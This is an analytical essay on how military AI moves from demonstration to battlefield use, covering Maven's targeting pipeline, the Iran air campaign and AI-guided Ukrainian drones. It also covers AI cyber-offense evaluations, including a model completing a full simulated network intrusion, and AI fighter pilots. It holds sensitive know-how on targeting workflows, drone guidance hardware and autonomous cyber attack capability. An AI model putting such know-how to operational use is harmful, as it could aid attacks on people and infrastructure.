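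Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a much harder test. The corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces, but the algorithms coped poorly with snow and tanks. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how staff collected new satellite images and got technology companies to retrain the models overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians, calling them "points of interest" to avoid the word "target". Kraus puts the number at 70 on some days, with a record of 267. Ukraine still had to decide which of them to hit and find weapons to hit them with, which became easier once the United States supplied HIMARS, a mobile launcher for guided rockets.

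### From sensor data to a strike order

Maven now does far more than label video. It takes in data including satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 the version used by Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The table shows how a target moves through the process.

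| Step | What has to happen | What shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find vehicles, people or equipment in images | Computer vision |
| Fusion | Put the images together with radar, signals and reports | One shared map in place of separate systems |
| Human review | Check what the object is, whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is | Language models that search and summarise the evidence |
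| Matching | Choose an aircraft or launcher for the strike | Software that ranks the options by time, distance and fuel |
| Approval and order | Get a commander's decision and send it to the unit | A digital request in place of a manual one |
| Strike and assessment | Reach the target, hit it and check the damage | Mainly the assessment, which uses the same map |

Data fusion may have saved more time than computer vision, which gets most of the attention. CSIS quotes Cukor as saying that staff used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and only 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that gathered the data instantly would have made the whole job about 33 times faster (1 ÷ 0.03), while instant analysis would have saved only 3% of their time. Cukor was giving an impression, and he has reason to favour the system he founded. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief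 AI officer, also says that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Language models shortened the steps around detection. Manson says they speed up the work that leads to a decision but don't find the targets. CSIS mentions officers asking questions in ordinary English and cites a former Maven official who claims the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections.

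This second upgrade took about three years to go from a staged demonstration to use in a major campaign, compared with nearly nine for computer vision. Palantir showed an illustrative version of its military language-model tools in 2023, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and had Claude running inside Maven during the Iran war in early 2026. The map, data feeds and trained users were already in place, so Palantir could add a language model to a system that many headquarters relied on.

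Removing Claude was harder. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that he couldn't simply switch on other models, because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work.

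The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Whitworth (2025), then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of Maven, repeated the comparison in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. He also said that another cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Both results come from exercises, without an enemy trying to hide or to corrupt the data, and neither Probasco nor Whitworth explains how the evaluators compared the quality of the decisions. Even if the new cell were only half as good as the old one, a hundredfold cut in staff would still be a large gain.

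The army wants to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. One artillery targeter's experience suggests how this can work in practice. He started out sceptical but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each object, according to GZERO Media's interview with Manson (2026). In the process that Manson studied in 2023 and 2024, people had been present at six points in the decision cycle, and computers were taking over three of them. People still made the final decision to strike, but they have to rely more on the software as it performs more of the earlier checks.

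### Where the figures for targets per day come from

Steckler reports an NGA official's claim that Maven's computer vision raised the number of targets staff got through in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS traces the tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, so the accounts by Steckler, CSIS and GZERO Media appear to rely on one person, whose agency made Maven's computer-vision models.

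The figures describe capacity, counting the targets that the system could "process", in GZERO Media's wording. A processed target is one that staff have moved through the software, and they may have rejected it. The published accounts don't specify whether the 5,000 refers to one headquarters or several, how many people did the work, or how many of the targets turned out to be real. The three numbers give a rough idea of how much faster the paperwork became, but they don't measure military value.

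CSIS blurs this distinction when it describes the more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But planners can spend months preparing targets for the first day of a war, and a high number of strikes is clearly possible without AI. American aircraft used roughly 29,000 munitions in Iraq in 2003, or nearly 1,000 a day over about a month, though some targets took several bombs. Maven's contribution lies more in letting fewer people prepare targets and add new ones quickly.

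### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days. Later editions report more than 11,000 as of 28 March and more than 13,000 as of 6 April. The daily pace can be roughly estimated from these totals and the 1,000 targets struck on the first day.

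| Days of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |
| All 38 | 13,000 | 340 |

At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed 190,000 in this period. American forces struck about 7% of that number, and even on the first day they used only a fifth of the claimed capacity. If the official's figure is even roughly right, target processing was no longer the slowest part of the campaign.

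Aircraft and weapons were one of the new limits, because better software can't make bombers return to base and reload many times faster. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, or about 380 a day, which is roughly one flight for each target. At that ratio, striking 5,000 targets a day would have taken about 13 times as many flights. The ratio is loose, because many combat flights drop nothing and missiles hit some targets without a crewed flight, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

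A shortage of worthwhile targets may also have limited the pace. The pace fell across all four periods, which could mean that American forces had hit the most valuable targets early, that crews and stocks were under strain, or that the remaining targets were harder to find. The published totals are consistent with all three explanations.

Maven's speed mattered most for targets that nobody had planned for. The Morung Express' *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which emerged during the fighting, or about 105 a day. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only minutes, so a headquarters that takes hours to approve a strike will miss it. Faster approval helps much less against a fixed target such as a building. CENTCOM told Manson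 that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

Computing power became a constraint as well. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026) that Maven's peak daily use of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, had risen by 4,425% during the campaign to about 20 billion. By the outlet's figures, this equals about 80,000 people using a paid AI account as heavily as they can. Stanley said his biggest fear was now whether the Pentagon could keep up with demand, rather than the enemy. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the NGA's director was already warning that year that Maven's growth strained his agency, while it planned to expand the number of users tenfold. Maven had 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six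 months.

The quality of the intelligence is a more serious limit. On the first day of the campaign, strikes killed at least 175 people at a school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Breaking Defense, which reports this, does not attribute the mistake to Maven and notes that similar errors happened before AI. But the case shows a weakness in measuring progress by speed, because a faster process can also turn an outdated record into a strike order before anyone checks it. Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. For that to happen, some of the time the software saves has to go into checking.

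### Whether the speed helped to win

Steckler judges that the bombardment of Iran brought no strategic success and that AI has not changed how America fights. He compares the bombardment with Vietnam, where American aircraft flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and the number of sorties became a notoriously bad measure of success. Manson made a similar point to Hendrix in April 2026, saying that the United States had not achieved its own stated aims. She cited a recent warning by Jim Mattis, a former defense secretary, that targetry was no substitute for strategy.

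The administration disagrees. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) claims that American forces met the president's objectives in 38 days and that Iran then agreed to a ceasefire and to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Department of War (2026) added that Iran would work with the president on abandoning its pursuit of nuclear weapons. But the department's summary of the Iranian foreign minister's statement mentions only negotiations, a ceasefire and two weeks of safe passage for ships. The administration made these claims when talks had barely begun, and Steckler still held the opposite view in August.

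The evidence of a military effect is better. *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026) shows that Iranian missile and drone launches fell sharply between 28 February and 3 March, when American forces were striking quickly. According to CENTCOM, launch rates were down by more than 90% by 25 March. The fast opening may have destroyed launchers before they could fire at American bases and ships. But Iran may also have been saving its missiles, and nobody can know how many it would have launched against a slower campaign.

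Both sides of this argument can be largely right. Maven probably helped American forces destroy more of Iran's weapons in the first days, which is a military gain. Whether Iran's government then gave up something it cared about depended on its willingness to keep fighting and on what the United States asked for, and finding targets faster does little to change either. No one can yet say how much of the military gain came from AI, because the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of how its forces had used it in Iran.

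### Cyber tools and their test scores

Targeting programs need aircraft to act on their results, and a shortage of aircraft held Maven's output to a fraction of its capacity. A cyber agent needs only computers, so its owner can run as many copies as those computers can handle. Demonstrations should therefore turn into military value soonest in cyber operations. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cyber operations are also a good subject for AI to learn, because developers can produce useful training data through experiments or by having programs compete with each other.

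The obvious first demonstration is the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and attack the same flaws in its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. DARPA had greatly simplified the task by using specially written programs and a stripped-down operating system. Later that week Mayhem entered a contest against 14 human teams and came last. In 2020 the Pentagon nevertheless awarded ForAllSecure a contract worth up to $45 million to use Mayhem to look for flaws in military software.

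DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. It used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and banks run, whereas the contest nine years earlier had used artificial programs. The finalists' systems combined language models with older methods. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

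The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, built a simulated company network to test whether a machine could carry an attack through a whole network, which neither contest had measured. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look to full control. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

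A small improvement at each step can produce a sudden jump in results like this. If every step has the same chance p of success and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is p³²:

- p = 90% gives a 3% chance of finishing
- p = 96% gives 27%
- p = 99% gives 72%

Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why models can look harmless on a long task for years and then complete it quite often one or two versions later.

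The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to under five months, and the models it tested that spring were ahead of the faster trend. Doubling every eight months nearly triples the length in a year, while doubling every five months increases it more than fivefold. Few measures of military technology have grown so quickly. The nuclear stockpile of the late 1940s grew more slowly, doubling every ten months.

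### Why a test score is not yet military value

The main limit of the network test, as the institute itself pointed out, is that the simulated network had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. These conditions favor an attacker who can run many cheap copies of an agent. If failures have no consequences, an agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. But if each failure has an even chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 46% (0.3 ÷ 0.65), however many copies the attacker has. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts on an undefended network is independent but not yet reliable, so it falls short of the level that Lohn calls "reliable and independent" on his scale of possible AI progress.

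Getting into the right network is a separate problem. Test designers give the agent a starting point, but a military target may have no connection to the internet, and attackers often need months to get access. Hackers had been inside Ukrainian electricity companies' systems for at least six months before they cut off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. The companies restored power within hours, partly by sending staff to operate switches by hand.

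Attackers also need to know what the target does. Stuxnet, the program that damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, worked only because its makers knew in detail which equipment the plant used and how its operators had set it up. Full control of an office network may be of little use if the machines that matter are elsewhere. A language model can help by reading stolen documents quickly, but the attacker has to obtain them first. A real network, unlike one in a test, may also change after the attacker studies it and before the attack.

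Military planners then need the effect at a particular hour and on a particular target. Russia came close to this in February 2022, when it disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine. The attack came on time, but it also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, and Ukraine's government and army kept fighting by using other communication links. Lohn notes that Russia mostly preferred conventional weapons in that war, which somewhat supports the view that cyberattacks offer less than people believed. He writes that cyberattacks have done great economic damage but have had more muted military effects. He adds that this assessment may undervalue the information that intruders quietly collect.

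In cyber operations, a defender can run the same AI models as the attacker to look for the same software flaws. If the defender finds and repairs a flaw first, every copy of the attacking agent that relied on it loses its value at once. Defenders who can't get the leading models can use open-weight ones, which trail the best by months, but attackers can use them too.

Lohn collected nine arguments for an advantage to defenders and nine for attackers, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Defenders design the network, can watch it, and can build it to keep working after a breach. Attackers need only one success and can choose when and where to strike. Some of these points will change as AI improves. Attacks take time, which helps defenders, but that argument looks weaker if agents can do in an hour what used to take a team several days. Defenders' greater bureaucracy may help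 attackers for much longer, because repairs must be approved and installed, and a power company or an air force can't restart its control systems whenever a model finds a flaw. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install the repairs, attackers will gain while the backlog lasts, even when defenders have the better model.

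## How autonomous drones and aircraft improve once they are used

Unlike a cyber agent, which can run on any powerful enough computer, drone software has to work with a cheap processor, a shaking camera and a jammed radio. Ukrainian companies have been improving this software in combat since about 2024, mostly to guide drones over the last few hundred metres of an attack. The US Air Force and DARPA have worked for longer on software that flies fighter jets, but have tried it only in simulators and on test ranges.

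### Terminal guidance step by step

Without guidance, an FPV pilot steers by video until the moment of impact. Terminal guidance takes over the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes how a pilot uses the VGI-9, one of the most common systems:

1. The pilot enters a PIN before the flight, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its guidance, and then flies it by hand to the target area.
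2. The screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link gets too weak, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out of the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target, checks it by eye and locks on to it.
4. The onboard computer follows the target through the video and steers towards it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards a tank's thinnest armour.
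5. If the link fails, the drone carries on to the target alone.

The Fourth Law's system uses two algorithms for the fourth step, one to follow the target and one to fly the drone. A neural network also updates the target's outline as the target moves.

The last few hundred metres matter most because portable Russian jammers protect a zone of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes control for the final 500 metres, so the pilot can lock on before the drone enters that zone. At 80 km/h, the drone then crosses 300 metres in about 14 seconds without the pilot's help. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, according to CSIS, and the drone flies another 44 to 67 metres in that time.

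With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target and the drone only carries out the attack. It therefore doesn't meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls terminal guidance "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

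The American Maverick missile, which entered service in 1972, could lock on to a television picture of its target. Steckler points out that American weapons have had terminal guidance and automatic target recognition for decades, and that the big change is how cheaply and widely forces now use them.

### From first drones to mass production

Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. That year Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones, of which only about 10,000 (0.5%) definitely had AI guidance. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that the true number may be much higher, and reports an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

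Use of several systems grew quickly in 2025. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Ukrainian units began using the Bumblebee, a drone funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, early in the year and had flown it on more than 1,000 combat flights by spring. The Fourth Law announced its TFL-1 guidance module in July. In September, the company and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, began mass-producing drones with guidance built in. By January 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian formations were using the module, according to the defence newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, had predicted that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months of the September launch, or by June 2026 at the latest.

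It is hard to tell whether that happened, because Ukraine has not published the share of its drones that have guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported in July that FPV drones began receiving AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and that larger fixed-wing drones followed in spring 2026. These fixed-wing drones attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front. The largest number from a single supplier, the 60,000 drones with Norda Dynamics' software, would be only about 3% of the drones Ukraine ordered in 2024.

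Vyriy began mass production 18 months after the March 2024 demonstration, a pace comparable to that of the tank and the laser-guided bomb. Russia's Tyuvik attack drone took 11 months to go from its first showing in June 2024 to serial production in May 2025.

Some of the improvement came from companies watching their products fail. The American firm Skydio designed its X2 scout drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, which the Russians could easily jam in Ukraine. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing its successor, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without satellites. At first the X10D's visual navigation worked only below 30 metres, because its cameras couldn't see enough ground detail from higher up. Skydio raised that limit to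 300 metres with better software and its own flight data. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

### How good is the 70–80% figure?

CSIS's estimate that guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% comes from interviews. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officers and to Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. But the study does not report the number of flights or compare similar crews with and without guidance, and manufacturers benefit if buyers believe the figures.

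Estimates of the success rate with guidance are fairly consistent. Those of the rate without it vary a lot:

| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, overall finding | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| CSIS, interviews with operators | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | – |
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | – |
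| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 30–50% | About 80% |
| The Fourth Law, January 2026 | – | About 80% |

The official gave his estimate to Reuters, and the Christian Science Monitor carried it. Kirichenko (2025) doesn't say whether his figures are for average or experienced crews. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in an FPV team for six months, put the overall success rate at 20–30%, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*.

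The size of the improvement therefore depends mostly on the starting point. Going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold gain, but going from 50% to 80% is only a 1.6-fold gain. CSIS says that guided strikes are three to four times more likely to succeed, which is less than the midpoints of its own ranges imply. The Fourth Law claims an improvement of two to four times. A fivefold gain is probably too high for an average crew and about right for an inexperienced one.

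That would still be valuable, because most armies have many more inexperienced pilots than good ones. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the guidance in 30 minutes to a day. Guidance therefore raises the share of the force that can use the drones as well as the share of drones that get through jamming.

Operators also told CSIS that guided drones hit only within a "reasonable radius". A drone will probably hit the tank or trench it was sent against, but not necessarily its weakest point. The VGI-9 is more likely to disable a tank than destroy it.

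### The cost of getting one drone to its target

A simple calculation shows how much guidance saves:

cost per arrival = (price of drone + price of module) ÷ share of drones that arrive

Suppose a drone costs $500 and reaches its target 15% of the time. Each arrival then costs $500 ÷ 0.15, or about $3,300. If a $300 guidance module raises the arrival rate to 75%, each arrival costs $800 ÷ 0.75, or about $1,070. The arrival rate is five times as high, but the cost per arrival falls only to about a third because each drone costs 60% more. With $500,000, a force could buy 1,000 unguided drones and get 150 to their targets, or buy 625 guided ones and get about 470 there.

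Steckler's price of $300 for The Fourth Law's guidance modules is probably too high. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists that price for a different product, which helps pilots of interceptor drones spot Shaheds. The TFL-1 guidance module adds 10–20% to the price of an FPV drone, or $50 to $100 for a $500 drone, the same range that CSIS gives.

| Drone and pilot | Price per drone | Share arriving | Cost per arrival |
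|---|---|---|---|
| No module, typical pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| No module, skilled pilot | $500 | 40% | $1,250 |
| No module, best pilots | $500 | 50% | $1,000 |
| $300 module | $800 | 75% | $1,067 |
| $75 module | $575 | 75% | $767 |

With the best pilots, a $300 module would slightly increase the cost of each arrival. A $75 module saves money with every pilot in the table, though much less with the good pilots. The module's price therefore determines whether an army should put guidance on every drone or only on those for weaker crews.

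When a crew can fly only a limited number of attacks, the fivefold gain in arrivals may matter more than the threefold saving in money. At ten attacks a day, guidance raises the crew's arrivals from 1.5 to 7.5. However, the guided drones' poor precision reduces the benefit. If a hand-steered drone that arrives destroys a vehicle 60% of the time, and a guided one only 30%, the cost per destroyed vehicle falls by only about a third, from about $5,600 to $3,600.

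The Fourth Law's next product, the TFL-2 module launched in 2025, could change the cost per attack again because it lets a drone drop a bomb and return. The pilot picks a target, the computer uses the drone's speed and height and the wind to calculate when to release the bomb, and the pilot flies the drone home. The hardware consists of a camera, a laser range sensor and a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that hobbyists also use. A $600 drone that survives ten trips costs $60 per attack, plus the bombs.

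### What later results show

In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, tested AI-guided drones from seven companies. It was the first large Ukrainian trial to test AI guidance against a single set of criteria. Each company's drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. Six of the seven passed, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

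That result fits the CSIS figure quite well. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. At p = 75% this is 84%, so about six companies in seven would be expected to pass. But a true rate of 60% or 90% could easily have produced the same result, since there were at most 21 attempts. The published conditions don't mention jamming, smoke or bad weather.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in its account of the trial, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it did not give the underlying counts. Drone strikes of all kinds also rose, from about 105,800 in January to 252,460 in August, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). If both counts use the same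 method, the share of strikes that were AI-guided roughly quadrupled. AI-guided strikes in August can't have exceeded the total, so there were at most about 25,000 of them in January, or 24% of that month's strikes, and there may have been far fewer.

According to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026), Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, reported striking 188,145 targets in 435,700 attack missions between September and November 2026. That is about 43 targets per 100 missions, well above the 10–20% success rate that CSIS gives for drones without guidance. We can't tell from the total how much of the success came from guidance, because skilled pilots could already manage 30–50% without AI, and these are some of Ukraine's best units. The total also covers every type of drone, including bombers that may hit several targets in one flight.

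Software has also started to help against targets in the air, which is harder. In June 2026 Ukraine reported that an AI-guided interceptor had shot down a Shahed in a combat trial. The operator chose the target on a screen with one click, and the interceptor flew out, recognised the Shahed as it got close and steered into it, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Azhnyuk says that manoeuvring is harder than seeing the target, because the interceptor has to do it at high speed, in thin air and strong winds, and through the turbulence behind the Shahed.

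Faster targets leave little time after detection. The Fourth Law's detection module can spot a Shahed from up to 1,000 metres away in good weather. Russia's newer jet-powered version flies at 500 to 600 km/h and covers that distance in six or seven seconds.

### What slows further gains

Terminal guidance only has to recognise one object that a person has already picked out, but most further steps towards autonomy require the drone to interpret the scene around it, and small drones can't carry the computers for that. The object-detection models that do fit are weaker than their laboratory versions, and Steckler cites studies suggesting that the type usually fitted to drones has largely stopped improving on standard tests. Models that combine pictures with language could determine whether a vehicle is wrecked or belongs to the drone's own side, but they run far too slowly on small processors.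 A bigger computer needs a bigger battery, and together they soon make the drone expensive.

Ukrainian companies get around part of this by training small models that each do one job. One of them, ZIR, says its soap-bar-sized module can recognise targets such as infantry, trucks and tanks, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. The software can be copied for free, but fitting the module to a new type of drone still takes several weeks to a month.

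Bad weather also limits drones. Jajcay wrote that wind, rain, snow and fog all grounded his team's drones. Trench Art's *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them* (2025) claims that AI drones can now fly through both fog and jamming. The jamming claim has good support, but the fog claim is harder to believe as a general rule because steering by camera requires a usable image. Thermal cameras help in some conditions, but CSIS notes that fog, rain and snow can significantly weaken infrared sensors as well as ordinary ones.

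Military developers also have too little data. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and still uses human operators to help cars out of difficult situations. Nobody has a similar dataset for low flights over a changing battlefield. A high-flying aircraft can find its position by comparing the ground with satellite pictures, but an FPV drone flying just above the treetops has no such reference. Steckler also describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates another. When researchers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so hard to avoid accidents that they caused more of them.

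The war gives Ukraine more useful data than most countries have, and its companies often retrain their models as Russian camouflage changes. Retraining on this data is probably the main way that use improves the software, but a model trained on one front may do worse elsewhere, as Maven's did when it was first used in snow.

Autonomy has developed unevenly in Ukraine's drones, and no widely used model yet flies a whole mission alone. Long-range drones can follow routes of more than 1,000 points and cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide by comparing the ground below with stored images. But when CSIS published its study, a person still did most of the steering on the final approach of the Lyutyi, the long-range drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. On FPV drones, the pilot flies until the software takes over for the last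 part.

### Why swarms are harder

Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, counts a group of drones as a swarm only if every drone has full information about all the others and can make decisions without a leader, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The first combat swarms that the newsletter reported, in September 2025, had three to eight drones (Kryzhanivska, 2025, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). Swarmer was then working on groups of up to 25, with plans for 100.

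The amount of coordination grows much faster than the number of drones. A group of n drones contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs:

- 8 drones make 28 pairs
- 25 drones make 300
- 100 drones make 4,950

Drones in a swarm can broadcast to the whole group, so they don't need a separate radio link for every pair. But each drone still has to keep track of all the others, and jamming can leave different drones with different information. A swarm depends on radio even more than a single piloted drone does, whereas terminal guidance is valuable because it makes a drone less dependent on radio.

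In January 2026 The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that people often overstated what swarms could do, and that many so-called swarms had only basic coordination. The company sells its own products, but it also wants to build swarms eventually, so it has no obvious reason to play down what swarms can do. Swarmer says its technology has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but it is unclear from that total how many met Kupriienko's definition.

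The Fourth Law expects software to reduce pilots' work over the next two or three years without replacing them. It thinks drones may fly some standard missions without a pilot in five to ten years.

### AI pilots, from a simulator to production

American work on AI fighter pilots began with a much more impressive demonstration. DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials asked eight teams to write programs that could fly a simulated F-16 in a close-range fight. On 20 August 2020, the winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five fights.

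The contest favored the software. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, and guns were the only weapon. The program also took head-on shots that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The result showed that software could outfly a person in a precisely defined game, but gave little evidence about how well it could find an enemy or decide whether to fight.

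DARPA and the Air Force next moved the software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer could fly it. The aircraft first flew under AI control in December 2022, 28 months after the trials. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. By September 2023 the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 600 metres of each other at a combined speed of about 1,900 km/h. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they didn't need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which aircraft won.

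The uncrewed jets the Air Force is now buying are separate designs. In April 2024, it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October 2025, according to the Air Force. Production contracts followed in June 2026.

| System | Date | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, simulated F-16 | August 2020 | Flew the aircraft and aimed its gun | Set the rules and supplied perfect information |
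| X-62A | December 2022 to September 2023 | Flew combat manoeuvres, including against a crewed F-16 | Sat aboard, ready to take over |
| YFQ-42A | From August 2025 | Takes off, flies and lands at an operator's command | Plan the mission and give orders |
| YFQ-44A | From October 2025 | Handles the controls and throttle, follows a planned mission and returns to land | Supervise from the ground or another aircraft and give broad instructions |

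The new jets have so far shown less autonomy in public than the software did in 2020. This is sensible, because taking off, keeping formation and following a pilot's instructions are more useful to a squadron than winning a gunfight, which modern fighters rarely get into. The Air Force also says a person will decide when the jets use weapons. Their autonomy is now closer to that of an FPV drone than the early dogfights suggested, because a human chooses what to attack and software does much of the flying.

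Going from the simulator to production contracts took five years and ten months, compared with 18 months for terminal guidance in Ukraine. War explains only part of the difference. Ukrainian engineers were making a cheap version of an old idea for a drone that would be destroyed anyway. Crashing an uncrewed jet costs millions of dollars, and the X-62A had people aboard. The Americans also had to build a new aircraft, which Anduril says took 556 days from the start of design to first flight.

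Shield AI has worked on both sides of this comparison. It bought Heron Systems in 2021, and its Hivemind software now flies on the YFQ-44A. In the early summer of 2024 it also sent a few V-BAT scout drones to Ukraine. At first the drones relied mainly on better radios to cope with jamming. Later that year Shield AI demonstrated them with Hivemind, which helped them work out their position without satellite navigation. One passed a test against seven jammers. In another test, a V-BAT flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a HIMARS strike.

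Ukraine then ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones. The company could build only 120 a year, so at that rate the order would have taken at least 20 months to fill.

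## How quickly production grows

A manufacturer with more orders than it can fill, like Shield AI, can raise output a little within weeks by adding shifts on its existing lines. Converting another plant takes most of a year, and building a new one in the West usually takes at least two years. The new lines will still stand idle unless suppliers of motors, batteries and chips expand too.

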